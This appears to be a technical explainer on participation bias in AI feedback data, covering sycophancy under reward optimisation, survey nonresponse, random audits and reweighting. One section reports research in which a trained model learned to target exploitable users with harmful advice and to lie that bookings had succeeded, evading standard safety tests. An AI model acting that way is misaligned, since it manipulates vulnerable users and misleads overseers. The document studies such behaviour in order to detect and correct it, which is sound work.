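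$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{E[e^{\beta r}]}$$

This has the same form as the formula for participation bias, with $e^{\beta r}$ in place of the participation probability. Uneven participation gives some people more weight in the data, and training then gives some responses more weight in the assistant's behaviour. Unlike the participation probability, $e^{\beta r}$ grows exponentially as optimisation gets stronger.

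Suppose an assistant agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer agreement to correction in 55% of comparisons. The reward for agreeing is then 0.2 points higher. Training raises the rate of agreement to about 40% if $\beta$ is 5, and to 65% if $\beta$ is 10, which is more often than raters preferred agreement. If the assistant had initially agreed only 1% of the time, the rate at $\beta = 5$ would still be below 3%, because this training can only reweight responses that the assistant already gives. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model that is confident of the right answer, whatever the user believes, is largely protected.

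The goodbyes in Meta's experiment fit the same pattern. If the reward is the log of the chance of a heart, and a goodbye doubles that chance, training multiplies the odds of a goodbye by $2^\beta$. At $\beta = 2$, this is a fourfold increase, about the size of the rise from 0.72% to 2.8%. Meta's training was more complicated, so the match illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test it.

#### Why light training can be a poor guide

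Weak optimisation favours whichever kind of response has the higher average reward, but under strong optimisation a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing responses score −1 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, score 2. Agreeing responses score lower on average, and at $\beta = 0.5$ training reduces their share from 20% to 17%. At $\beta = 2$, the high scores of the charming responses raise that share to 58%. A developer who tested only the lightly trained version would conclude that the reward discouraged sycophancy.

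#### Where the bias in the reward comes from

In this analysis, the bias comes from comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. It depends on the average log-odds of the choices, not on how many comparisons agreement wins. If agreement gets 55% of the vote in nine comparisons out of ten but only 5% in the tenth, the reward slightly favours correction on average.

Shapira and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people may favour agreement more when rating answers to their own prompts, because someone who holds a false belief will often prefer an answer that supports it. This would matter for thumbs ratings, which always come from the person who had the conversation, whereas a paid annotator usually judges someone else's. Getting more users to rate would not remove this bias, because they would still be rating their own conversations.

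The researchers tested whether existing reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Publicly available reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the reward model picked the best of several responses from an assistant, sycophancy increased with the number of responses on those prompts and decreased on the others. The analysis therefore correctly predicted the direction of change, which was towards less sycophancy on most prompts. However, the researchers had instructed a model to agree or to correct, so the share of prompts with a bias towards agreement could differ for responses that an assistant writes without such instructions.

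A bias in raw ratings does not always reach the reward model. In the Claude study, Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard Anthropic reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite risky responses. Choosing the best of up to 32 responses by its scores barely changed the rate of risky ones. That is better than the thumbs data alone would suggest, but the reward model still did little to discourage risky responses.

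Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing this agreement, which is 0.2 points in the 55% example. Applying the penalty requires reliably detecting both the false belief and the agreement. They leave testing the penalty to future work.

### Training on a few exploitable users

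An average over all users can hide harm to a small group if the assistant can tell who belongs to it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users described problems such as addiction or anger. Most rewarded good advice, but some rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour.

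Even when only 2% of users were exploitable in this way, the model learned to identify them and encourage harm, while still giving the rest appropriate advice. In one pair of conversations, a man wrote that he had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. The model suggested exploring the causes of his stress when the notes about him described an independent person, but blamed his staff and family when the notes described a gullible one.

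Another language model played the users and gave the ratings, and the notes contained clear clues about who was exploitable, so the 2% figure is not a threshold for real assistants. In follow-up tests with subtler clues, half the users were exploitable, and in some of these tests the model had more trouble telling the groups apart. The experiment does show that even a very small group can shape how an assistant treats its members, because learning to treat them differently does not lower everyone else's ratings.

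Participation bias could make such a group a larger share of the data than of the population. If 0.5% of users were exploitable and they rated four times as often as other people, they would supply about 2% of the ratings. Weighting the ratings to match the population would reduce their influence on the assistant's general behaviour, but the incentive to exploit them would remain, because the harmful response would still earn the best rating from those users. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are harder to target, since a model generally has no information about who will grade it.

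In another setting, the assistant tried to book a trip or a restaurant table, and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Admitting the error tended to earn poor ratings, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It would have learned the same lie even if every user had rated it, because nobody could discover the problem until later.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harmful behavior. The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored no differently than it had before training. Adding ordinary safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming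 that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

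## Measuring how far participants differ from all users

A developer can check for participation bias in three ways. The easiest is to compare people who give feedback with all users on traits that the logs already record. It takes a little more work to count how often each group contributes and how much of the feedback comes from the most active people. Asking a random sample of users for ratings takes the most work, but it is the only check that measures the preferences of people who don't volunteer them.

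*Tests for evaluating nonresponse bias in surveys* explains that assessing nonresponse bias typically requires an accurate outside source or detailed records on everyone who could have answered. Nobody publishes the true share of people who prefer concise answers, so an assistant's developer has to start from its own records.

### Comparing recorded traits

For each trait, such as language, region, task, device or time of day, the developer compares each group's share of the target population with its share of the feedback. With a million users, almost any gap is statistically significant, so the size of the gap matters more than its significance. Each kind of feedback also needs its own comparison. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that users' likelihood of writing comments varied by region, but their likelihood of giving thumbs ratings did not.

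A gap causes bias only if the groups want different things. Take the million users of whom 60% prefer concise answers but only 33% of voters do. Phone users make up 58% of the population. If people's devices determine how often they vote, phone users cast only 24% of the votes. Among voters, 93% of phone users and 14% of laptop users prefer concise answers, so the wrong mix of devices changes the result by

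$$(0.24 - 0.58) \times (0.93 - 0.14) \approx -0.27$$

That is the whole error. If participation depends on preference instead, the same calculation finds only part of it.

| | Rate depends on device | Rate depends on preference |
|---|---|---|
| Phone users' share of all users | 58% | 58% |
| Phone users' share of votes | 24% | 37% |
| Participation rate, phone / laptop | 0.75% / 3.25% | 1.14% / 2.71% |
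| Error due to the mix of devices | 26.7 points | 16.3 points |
| Error within devices | 0 | 10.3 points |

The developer can use the logs and the votes to calculate every row except the last. The last row depends on how voters differ from non-voters with the same device, and the logs don't record non-voters' preferences.

Sharma and colleagues met this limit when trying to explain why risky conversations had become more common among the Claude conversations that users rated. High-risk topics had grown as a share of the ratings, but risky conversations had also become more common within those topics, so the change in topics could not explain the whole rise. The researchers could not tell whether more vulnerable people had started giving feedback on the same topics.

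A sample can match the population's demographics and still give inaccurate results. In 2016 Pew Research Center compared nine online volunteer samples with benchmarks and found that a sample's demographic profile poorly predicted its accuracy. Errors averaged 15.1 percentage points for Hispanic respondents and 11.3 for Black respondents, so the volunteers from these groups were often unlike the rest of their group.

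### Participation rates and the most active raters

A group's participation rate is the number of times it contributed divided by the number of times it could have. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest measuring how selective the feedback is by dividing the highest rate for any topic by the lowest. They cite a deployed assistant where this ratio exceeded 28 to 1. The estimate of the assistant's quality was 34% from the raw feedback and 83% after correction. The corrected figure comes from an earlier publication of the same correction method, so it doesn't independently confirm the size of the bias.

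The ratio is unreliable for small groups. If people rate 1% of conversations, a topic with 100 conversations has a 37% chance of getting no ratings, which would make the ratio infinite. Morandi and Viswanathan avoid this with a statistical model that pulls the estimates for small topics towards the average.

Even an accurate ratio can mislead readers about how hard the bias is to correct. In the table, laptop users vote 4.3 times as often as phone users when device determines participation and 2.4 times as often when preference does, but the second case is harder to correct. Overall response rates are also a poor guide to bias. The National Academies cite a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and its bias.

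The developer should also calculate what share of the feedback comes from the most active people. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) does this for Community Notes, where users of the social network X rate notes that add context to posts. It sorts raters by activity and plots the cumulative share of ratings against the cumulative share of raters, which gives a Lorenz curve. The Gini coefficient summarises the curve as a number from 0, when everyone contributes equally, to 1, when one person contributes nearly everything. Most raters had given only a few ratings, and a small group had given very many.

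Averages can hide such a group. *3D Arena* (2025) reports 123,243 votes from 8,096 people on a website for comparing AI-generated 3D objects. The median voter cast 8 votes and the mean was 15.2. Only 3.7% of people cast more than 50, which the paper interprets as broad engagement without a few "super voters". But given these figures, the most active 3.7% could have cast anywhere from about 12% to 66% of the votes. Publishing their actual share would show how concentrated the voting was.

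Measuring concentration also requires a baseline. In the phone simulation by Yang and colleagues, the busiest 30% of phones did 54% of the computation even when every phone was always available, because some people had more data. For an assistant, it is useful to compare active raters' share of ratings with their share of conversations, or with their share of users if the target population is people.

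Unequal activity is harmless if active raters want what everyone else wants. The developer can partly test whether they do by recalculating the results without the most active raters, or by giving each rater one vote. Survey researchers also compare early respondents with late ones. A developer could similarly compare people who rate an assistant unprompted with people who rate it only after a reminder. If their preferences differ, people who never rate may differ even more, but that is a guess because the developer has no ratings from them.

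### Comparing volunteered ratings with a random audit

A random audit sample lets developers measure how participants differ from all users instead of guessing. They pick users or responses at random and collect ratings from those users or on those responses, even where there would otherwise have been no feedback.

The clearest example comes from internet radio. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) studied Yahoo's LaunchCast, where listeners could rate the current song from one to five. In 2006, 35,786 listeners each rated ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000 for a study. The paper focuses on 5,400 listeners who had already rated at least ten songs unprompted. Ratings of four and five were many times more common among the unprompted ratings than among the ratings of randomly picked songs.

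The researchers used both sets of ratings to estimate the participation probability for each level of liking. To get the probability for fives, they took 400 of the listeners and divided the share of all listener–song pairs with a volunteered five by the share that would have been fives if every listener had rated every song, which they estimated from the random songs. A listener had a 22.5% chance of rating a song they would give a five, but only a 1.4% chance of rating a song they would give a one.

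The difference came from the choice of songs, not from a change in how listeners rated them. About 1,700 of the study's ratings covered songs that the same person had already rated, and the old and new ratings agreed well.

Disliked songs rarely got ratings, even though 78% of listeners said they rated songs they hated "very often", compared with 37% for songs they felt neutral about. Listeners could steer their stations towards music they liked, so they probably heard few songs they hated. Similarly, someone who stops asking an assistant for legal advice after a bad answer gets no more bad legal answers to rate.

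The LaunchCast audit chose songs at random, but its listeners volunteered by clicking a link. It therefore measured bias in which songs people rated, but not in which people gave ratings. An audit of an assistant has the same problem if many of the people it selects refuse to answer. Such an audit also leaves out people who have quit the service, and it can't detect preferences that people will later regret unless someone asks them again.

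Even a small audit can detect a large error. If 60% of users prefer concise answers, a random sample of 100 users estimates that share with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is enough to detect a 27-point error. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 1,000 users, and each group the developer wants to check separately needs its own sample.

The developer should not pool the audit with the volunteered votes. Adding 400 random answers to the 18,000 votes would only change the result from 33% to 34%. The 400 answers alone would give an estimate within about 5 points of the truth. Meng recommends giving small, high-quality datasets far more weight than their size suggests.

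### From the error to a correlation

Meng's identity shows how small a tendency can cause a large error. The covariance in the formula for participation bias is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. If $f$ is the fraction of users who took part, the standard deviation of participation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, and dividing by $f$ gives

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

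where $\rho$ is the correlation between participation and preference and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the preference.

In the example, 18,000 of 1,000,000 users voted, so $f$ is 0.018 and the square root is 7.39. With 60% preferring concise answers, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}$, or 0.49. The error was −0.267, so

$$\rho = \frac{-0.267}{7.39 \times 0.49} = -0.074$$

When few people take part, the correlation can't be large, so −0.074 is not negligible here, even though it would look that way in most research. If all 18,000 votes had come from people who prefer detailed answers, the correlation would still have been only −0.17. Meng gives general limits of this kind and warns against judging the correlation by ordinary standards.

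An audit reveals the error, which lets a developer calculate $\rho$. Without an audit, a developer can take a range of correlations from similar datasets and see how much the conclusion would change, as Meng suggests for elections. Each correlation applies only to one question, though, so feedback that is badly biased on length may be accurate on tone.

The identity also gives the equivalent random sample, which for the 18,000 votes is three or four people. A simple random sample of $m$ people has an average squared error of about $\sigma^2/m$. Setting this equal to the squared error of the votes gives

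$$m = \frac{\sigma^2}{\text{error}^2} = \frac{0.24}{0.267^2} \approx 3.4$$

The usual margin of error does not reflect this. Meng showed that the error, measured in standard errors of a random sample of the same size, is $\rho\sqrt{N-1}$, where $N$ is the population. That is 74 standard errors for a million users and 737 for 100 million users with the same habits. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found this pattern across states in a poll on the 2024 US presidential election. The error in the estimate of Donald Trump's vote was within two standard errors in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but more than ten in states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas. The bias remained even though the pollsters had matched their sample to the population on recorded traits.

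### The vaccination surveys

Two very large American surveys made this kind of error in 2021. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) compared the surveys' estimates of how many adults had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose with official figures. Delphi-Facebook, which recruited Facebook users, had about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 per wave. By May, Delphi-Facebook's estimate was too high by 17 percentage points and Household Pulse's by 14. An online panel run by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses, was much closer.

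For a yes-or-no question, $\sigma^2$ is at most 0.25, so the equivalent random sample for Delphi-Facebook was at most $0.25/0.17^2$, or fewer than nine people. Both surveys had weighted their responses to match the population more closely. Weighting corrects for having too many people of a certain age, for example, but not for vaccinated people being more willing to answer than unvaccinated people of the same age.

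*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply defending the Facebook survey, accepts that the survey overestimated vaccination but objects to judging it on that basis, because its purpose was to detect changes quickly in small areas, such as a sudden rise in symptoms. For decisions about where to send resources, the reply estimates the survey's effective sample size at thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. It also notes that the correlation treats every error as a sampling error. If some people falsely said they were vaccinated, the calculated correlation would rise even with no change in who responded. An audit of an assistant should therefore use the same question as the feedback button, or differences in wording will look like participation bias.

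Biased data can still show trends if the bias stays roughly constant, but in other settings it often hasn't. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates. The eight surveys that began between February and June 2021 had a median error of 2.6 percentage points, and seven of them were too low. Across all 34, the median error was 9.8 points, and 24 were too high by a statistically significant amount. Part of the change may come from differences in the surveys' methods, but a trend drawn through them would have exaggerated the rise in vaccination.

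*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found a result similar to the American one in India, where it examined the international version of the Facebook survey. That survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, overestimated first doses by an average of 37 points. A smaller survey by the polling company CVoter, with a median of 2,700 responses, was off by 14 points.

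### Why ordinary tests miss the bias

Machine-learning teams usually test a model on data they kept out of training. If those data also come from participants, they have the same bias as the training data, so the test won't reveal it. Suppose a developer sets aside 3,600 of the 18,000 votes, and about 1,200 of those 3,600 favour concise answers. A reward model trained on the rest predicts that 33% of votes will favour concise answers, which matches the votes set aside.

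As Marlin and colleagues made a standard prediction model for LaunchCast ratings more complex, it fitted the volunteered ratings better but became slightly worse at predicting ratings of random songs.

Testing on people kept out of training entirely is better, but not enough. In *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021) divide data into three sets: training data from participating devices, new data from the same devices, and data from devices that took no part in training. They call the difference in error between the last two the participation gap, and they found significant gaps in six image and text tasks. The method shows how well a model works for unfamiliar people, but it assumes that participants are a random draw from the population, so it can't detect differences between phones that can take part and phones that never can.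 It would have the same limitation for an assistant, because the people held out would still be people who give ratings.

Simulated users can hide even the participation gap. Yuan and colleagues found a clear gap for handwritten digits when each device held one person's handwriting. The gap almost disappeared when they instead simulated devices by splitting the digits by label.

A live A/B test includes people who don't give feedback, but it still misses their preferences if the developer scores it by counting feedback. Suppose half the million users get concise answers and half get detailed ones, and people press thumbs-up only for the kind they prefer, at the same rates of 1% for those who prefer concise answers and 3% for those who prefer detail. The concise version gets 3,000 thumbs-up and the detailed version gets 6,000. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, but within each group,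 people who prefer detail are still three times as likely to press the button when they get what they prefer. OpenAI's launch tests for the GPT-4o update had some of this weakness because thumbs ratings were among their measures. Google's live test of its Gboard query filter could reveal a shortfall because it counted clicks from everyone who saw a suggestion, including people whose phones could not train the filter.

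A live test can avoid the problem by using a measure that covers everyone in the test, or by auditing a random sample from each version.

### Judging a correction

Comparing participants with all users on a trait is no longer a useful check once a developer has corrected the data for that trait. If the developer weights the votes so that phone users count for 58%, the gap in device use disappears whether or not the estimate has improved. Pew Research Center notes that survey companies often force a sample to match the population on certain traits, and that those traits then provide no evidence about the sample's quality.

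The developer should therefore leave some recorded traits out of the correction. Before designing the correction, the developer should also reserve part of the audit and decide how large an error to tolerate. The correction fails if the new estimate differs from the reserved audit by more than this tolerance, either overall or for any group large enough to measure. It also fails if a reward model trained on the corrected data predicts the choices in the reserved audit no better than one trained on the uncorrected data. Wider gaps on the omitted traits are a warning but not a failure by themselves, because those traits may be unrelated to preference.

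If participation depends on preference, weighting the votes by device raises the estimated share of users who prefer concise answers only to just under 50%. An audit that finds the share is 60%, with a margin of error of 5 points, shows that the weighting has failed to correct the bias. The reward model would still rank detailed answers first.

By Meng's measure, which includes the bias that remains after this correction, the weighted votes are only as accurate as a random sample of about 22 people. Survey researchers often report a different effective sample size, which allows for the precision lost to unequal weights. Here it would be about 15,000, which would make the correction look excellent. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that this figure ignores any bias that the weights leave behind.

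An audit can also be too small to show whether a correction worked. If the tolerance is 3 points, an audit with a 5-point margin of error can show that a correction failed badly but not that it succeeded. Auditing about 4,000 people would reduce the margin to 1.5 points, and a corrected estimate within 1.5 points of the audit result would then pass.

The developer has to repeat the checks as the assistant and its users change. The correlation is a poor measure of changes in who participates, because it also depends on what people want. If the share of users preferring concise answers rose from 60% to 90%, while participation stayed at 1% among them and 3% among everyone else, the correlation would move from −0.074 to −0.055. Comparing the participation rates directly, as the LaunchCast researchers did for each level of liking, avoids this problem.

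Morandi and Viswanathan propose three automatic alarms, triggered by a change in the mix of topics, strong evidence that a topic's share of positive ratings has changed, or a sustained rise in conversations that fit no known topic. They have not tested these alarms on live traffic. The alarms would miss a change in who gives feedback if the topics and ratings still looked the same, so the developer still needs a new audit after each major release.

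## Collecting preferences from people who would be missing

A developer can choose people and ask for their preferences instead of waiting for volunteers. An invitation would reach users who do not know about the feedback features, as was true of many of the non-raters in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey. It might also draw answers from users who keep quiet because they are satisfied, but it would be less effective with those who lack the time or interest.

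Bias can therefore return if some kinds of people accept the invitation more often than others. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) analysed 8,880 customer-support sessions, of which only 537 had a survey rating from the customer. A model estimated satisfaction from the transcript of every session. Its estimates averaged 3.62 for the rated sessions and 2.91 for the others, so using the rated sessions alone would overstate average satisfaction by about two-thirds of a point. The researchers could check the model only on customers who gave ratings, so its estimates for the unrated sessions are less certain. Satisfied customers answered more often in this study, but Morandi and Viswanathan expect ratings of assistants to come mostly from people with complaints, so a developer can't safely guess the direction of the bias.

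### Running a random audit

A random audit sample needs a record of everyone the developer asked, including those who said nothing.

1. Draw responses by chance from all conversations, including those that ended abruptly, without regard to how the user reacted. If the target population is all users, draw users first and then one response from each.
2. Log each response's chance of selection. Suppose the developer asks about 1 in 1,000 English conversations and 1 in 100 Korean ones, to get enough Korean answers. Each English answer then stands for ten times as many conversations as each Korean one, and the totals are wrong unless the developer counts them that way.
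3. Ask everyone the same short question.
4. Record whether each person answered, refused, dismissed the question, ignored it or never saw it.
5. Choose a random subset of the people who did not answer, and try again with a different channel, a simpler question or a payment.
6. Let the follow-up answers represent everyone who missed the first invitation.

Bonawitz and colleagues set a precedent for the fourth step by logging every stage each phone reached in a round. A phone that finished training but failed to upload suggested a network problem, while one that failed just after loading the model suggested a fault in the model. From the logs, the team also learned that far more phones were dropping out than they had expected. Similar logs would help in an audit, because a question that never appeared on the screen needs a software fix, while one that users keep dismissing may need rewriting.

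### How many people to ask

For a yes-or-no preference held by a share $s$ of users, a simple random sample with a 95% margin of error $e$ needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times s(1-s)}{e^2}$$

answers. The number is largest when $s$ is one half. For a margin of five percentage points, that gives 0.9604 / 0.0025, or 385 answers after rounding up. If 20% of people respond, the developer must invite 385 / 0.2 = 1,925.

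Google used the same arithmetic to decide how many extra phones to invite to a round, and it has the same weakness here, because it replaces missing answers with answers from people who respond more readily. Closing the audit when the 385th answer arrives would make this worse by excluding slow responders, so the developer should keep the audit open for a fixed period.

Suppose 60% of users prefer concise answers, including 48% of those who respond to the first invitation and 63% of those who don't. The first 385 responses would then give an estimate of about 48%, with a margin of error of five points. Sending 7,700 more invitations would cut the margin to about two points, but the estimate would still be about 12 points too low.

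Following up works better. Of the 1,540 people who did not respond, the developer picks 240 at random and persuades them all to answer. Weighting the two groups by their true sizes gives 0.2 × 48% + 0.8 × 63%, which is 60%. The margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2 \times 0.48 \times 0.52}{385} + \frac{0.8^2 \times 0.63 \times 0.37}{240}} = 0.05$$

In 1946, the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a design for postal surveys in which interviewers visit a random subset of the households that did not reply. A developer can likewise follow up with a random subset of the people who would otherwise be missing, and can spend much more effort on each of them because the subset represents the rest.

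Some people will ignore the follow-up too. If 60% answer, the developer has to contact 400 people to get 240 answers, and the 160 who don't answer represent 32% of all users. If their preferences differ by 10 points from those of the people who answered, the estimate is off by another 3.2 points. The margin of error does not include this error, although a developer can calculate bounds on the error.

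#### Respecting a refusal

Choosing "don't ask again" is a decision, unlike ignoring a question, which the person may not have noticed. The developer should count that refusal and leave the person alone, even though this makes the estimate less certain. Apple made a similar trade-off when it limited Paulik and colleagues' phone system to people who had opted in.

The invitation should also tell users what data they share by answering. Several providers reserve the right to use a whole conversation once a user rates part of it, even if that user has opted out of training. An audit that relied on this rule without explaining it would collect data from people who had already refused. The audit could avoid this by asking for the rating alone and requesting the conversation separately.

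### Asking at random points in a conversation

Meta's users tended to leave hearts and thumbs-up as conversations ended, and they often didn't rate useful clarifying questions. Asking every user for a rating at the end would reproduce that pattern. Asking for a rating after each response with the same small probability, say 1 in 10,000, would also cover the middle of conversations. Longer conversations would then be more likely to be sampled, which is correct if the goal is to represent all responses but needs a correction if the goal is to represent all people.

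The question should appear with the response, because someone who leaves after a bad response won't see a question attached to the next one. The developer could also wait a week before asking a random half of the sample. A difference between the halves might reveal regret, as long as the delay doesn't change who answers.

An audit interrupts few people. With a million users, 1,925 invitations reach about one user in 520. Each interruption still takes some attention, perhaps during urgent work, and the user may click anything to dismiss the question. If the question compares two answers, randomly swapping their positions stops careless clicks from always favouring the same one, but those clicks still pull the result towards 50%. If 60% of users prefer one answer and a fifth of responses are random, the measured share is 58%.

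Longer questionnaires can lose casual users who have already agreed to take part. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey about chatbots, 81.4% of the 129 people who finished were daily users, compared with 28.7% of the 108 who completed only part of it. Average satisfaction with ChatGPT was 3.83 among those who finished and 3.50 among the 20 partial responders who rated it. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few ratings from partial responders, the comparison could easily have missed a real gap.

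Better tools can get more detailed feedback from people who are willing to make an effort. Sharma and colleagues, whose interviews showed why users give up on feedback, also had 20 people complete one writing task with ChatGPT and another with a modified interface that let them comment on particular passages and helped them clarify vague requests. With the modified interface, 91% of feedback messages stated exactly what to change, compared with 66% with ChatGPT, and the average message was 585 characters long instead of 242. The participants also reported more mental effort, and nine felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them. All 20 already knew how to use assistants, so the experiment does not show that such tools would bring in the beginners who never give feedback.

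### Paying people who match the population

Another option is to recruit people from outside the product. An early example is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), collected in late 2023. The researchers paid 1,500 people £9 an hour through Prolific to hold about six conversations each, using 21 language models in total. They aimed to match the British and American samples to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and partly corrected the skew that remained. All participants spoke English, and the dataset as a whole still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

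Kirk and colleagues used these ratings to test how much it matters who is asked. They repeatedly drew a small group, let it pick its favourite model, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that others rated poorly. In the American sample, groups of 100 men made worse choices for the population than groups of 100 people drawn from everyone. Groups of 100 white people made slightly better choices for the population on average than representative groups, but those choices left non-white people worse off. When people saw the most popular model among four or fewer, they ranked it first only 45% of the time, so even a representative sample cannot produce one assistant that suits everyone.

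Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) used a similar method in a much larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States across 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant talked to two unnamed models at once and chose between them, and the researchers weighted the results to match the census. Age affected the rankings most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Feedback from a button used mainly by young people would have exaggerated the model's popularity.

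Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and stands to gain if developers value recruited samples. They released the data, so others can check the result.

#### What payment changes

Paid participants have signed up to do tasks for money, and matching their ages to the census doesn't make them otherwise typical. *Talking Surveys* (2025), an experiment with animated interviewers, had no drop-outs from its paid online panel, but warned that payment might have selected unusually motivated people. A perfect completion rate among those who joined gives no information about people who would never join.

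Payment also attracts some people who want to finish quickly. Petrova and colleagues used a language model to detect one-word and copied messages, and they removed anyone who received three warnings, fewer than 1.6% of participants. This catches careless conversation but would miss someone who talks sensibly and then picks a winner at random.

A panel can resemble an assistant's users but use the assistant for different things. When Petrova and colleagues let participants choose their own topics, 71.5% of the conversations were information-seeking and only 2.4% were technical assistance. Someone who brings a failing program to an assistant at work may want something different from someone who is paid to chat for 15 minutes and asks about sport. A panel is therefore better for learning how tastes differ between groups, and a random audit is better for learning how people judge answers they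 needed.

#### Offering answers that people disagree about

Even people in a well-chosen sample cannot express a preference for an answer they never see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by Meta and its collaborators of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday requests, participants chose among four model responses, three of which the researchers had curated by hand to reflect different values. For example, one response to someone grieving might appeal to faith, while another might offer secular comfort.

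People's preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers also gave the requests to 21 language models, whose English responses covered only 41% of the range of preferences found among people. When a model wrote four responses independently, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

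Varying the responses made preferences much easier to learn. The researchers had a language model make choices that favoured one set of values, then trained other models on those choices. The trained models beat the originals on those values only about half the time when the choices were between ordinary responses, but about 70% to 90% of the time when the responses were varied. So a developer who shows a representative panel four near-identical answers could wrongly conclude that everyone wants the same thing.

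### Limiting each person's contributions

Zhang and colleagues then collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators, who passed through training and attention tests. The median annotator made 67 comparisons. That is useful for learning individual tastes, but it adds less to an estimate of what a population wants, because answers from one person tend to resemble each other. If $m$ answers from the same person have a correlation of $r$, they are worth about

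$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

answers from different people. With a correlation of 0.2, ten answers are worth 3.6 and 67 answers are worth 4.7. A developer studying the population would do better to stop at ten and spend the rest of the budget on more people.

With volunteers, a cap also limits how much a few people can dominate the data. Suppose 10 users give 50 ratings each and 90 users give 2 each. The first group supplies 74% of the ratings. Keeping at most five from each person reduces that to 22%. The developer should choose the five at random, since the first five might all come from someone's first day. A cap makes less sense if the target population is all conversations, because it discards ratings from people who account for much of the use. Whatever the target population, a cap adds no ratings from people who never give any.

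Google limited repeat contributions by making each phone wait before contributing again. Xu and colleagues report that training for a Spanish keyboard model used 6,500 phones per round from a population of about 4.2 million. If the phones had taken strict turns, each would have returned after about 647 rounds, but with a 24-hour wait, some returned after 313. Daly and colleagues report that even with a 144-hour wait, a phone could contribute up to eight times in 5,000 rounds of training an English model.

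Google's newer system collects the data first and schedules its use afterwards, which allows a much tighter limit. For the English model, it gathered 11.8 million uploads and used none of them more than three times in 5,000 rounds. An assistant's developer can do the same by storing all ratings and applying the limit before training. A minimum wait between invitations is still worthwhile, mainly to avoid pestering people.

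### Scheduling requests and relaxing the conditions

Google's server also suggested when each phone should reconnect, a method that Bonawitz and colleagues call pace steering. In large populations, the server randomized these times so that phones did not all connect at once, and adjusted them for the daily cycle in how many phones were active. In small populations, it had phones reconnect at about the same time so that a round had enough of them. Whatever time the server suggested, a phone could still check in only when it met the entry conditions.

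A developer who sends every audit question at 9 a.m. California time would repeat the time-zone bias of early federated learning on phones. Sampling responses as they occur spreads the questions over the day in proportion to use. People also need time to reply, just as asynchronous training gave slow phones time to finish.

Relaxing the entry conditions brings in devices that scheduling cannot reach. *Mayfly* (2024) describes a system for calculating statistics from data on phones. A version that did not require charging or an unmetered network reached 76% of devices. Several set-ups that required phones to be idle, charging and on Wi-Fi reached between about 20% and 49%. Their results varied this much under the same three conditions, so other design choices mattered too.

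Training away from a charger and Wi-Fi can drain the phone owner's battery and use up their mobile data. *Applied Federated Learning: Architectural Design* (2022), a different paper from the Gboard study with the same main title, warns that a poor experience may lead people to delete the app, which would remove them from the data altogether. In *FLINT* (2023), which describes a platform at LinkedIn, the conditions for training depend on the model. Small models do not require a phone to be charging, but a model that uses the processor heavily should run only if the battery is more than 80% full.

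The same principle applies to requests for feedback. A developer can ask anyone in the random sample a one-tap question, and keep the 15-minute comparisons for people who have agreed to do them and are being paid.

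## Reweighting when participation depends on recorded traits

Users volunteer far more feedback than the hundreds or thousands of answers that audits and paid panels yield. A developer can reweight this feedback by counting some votes more than others, so that the voters as a whole match the target population. Survey statisticians have four main methods for this, all of which assume that people with the same recorded traits (such as device, language or age) want the same things on average whether or not they give feedback. The assumption fails when people rate because they are satisfied or dissatisfied, and that case needs other methods.

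### Inverse-probability weighting

Inverse-probability weighting counts each contribution in proportion to one divided by its participation probability. For a target population of $N$ people, the estimate is

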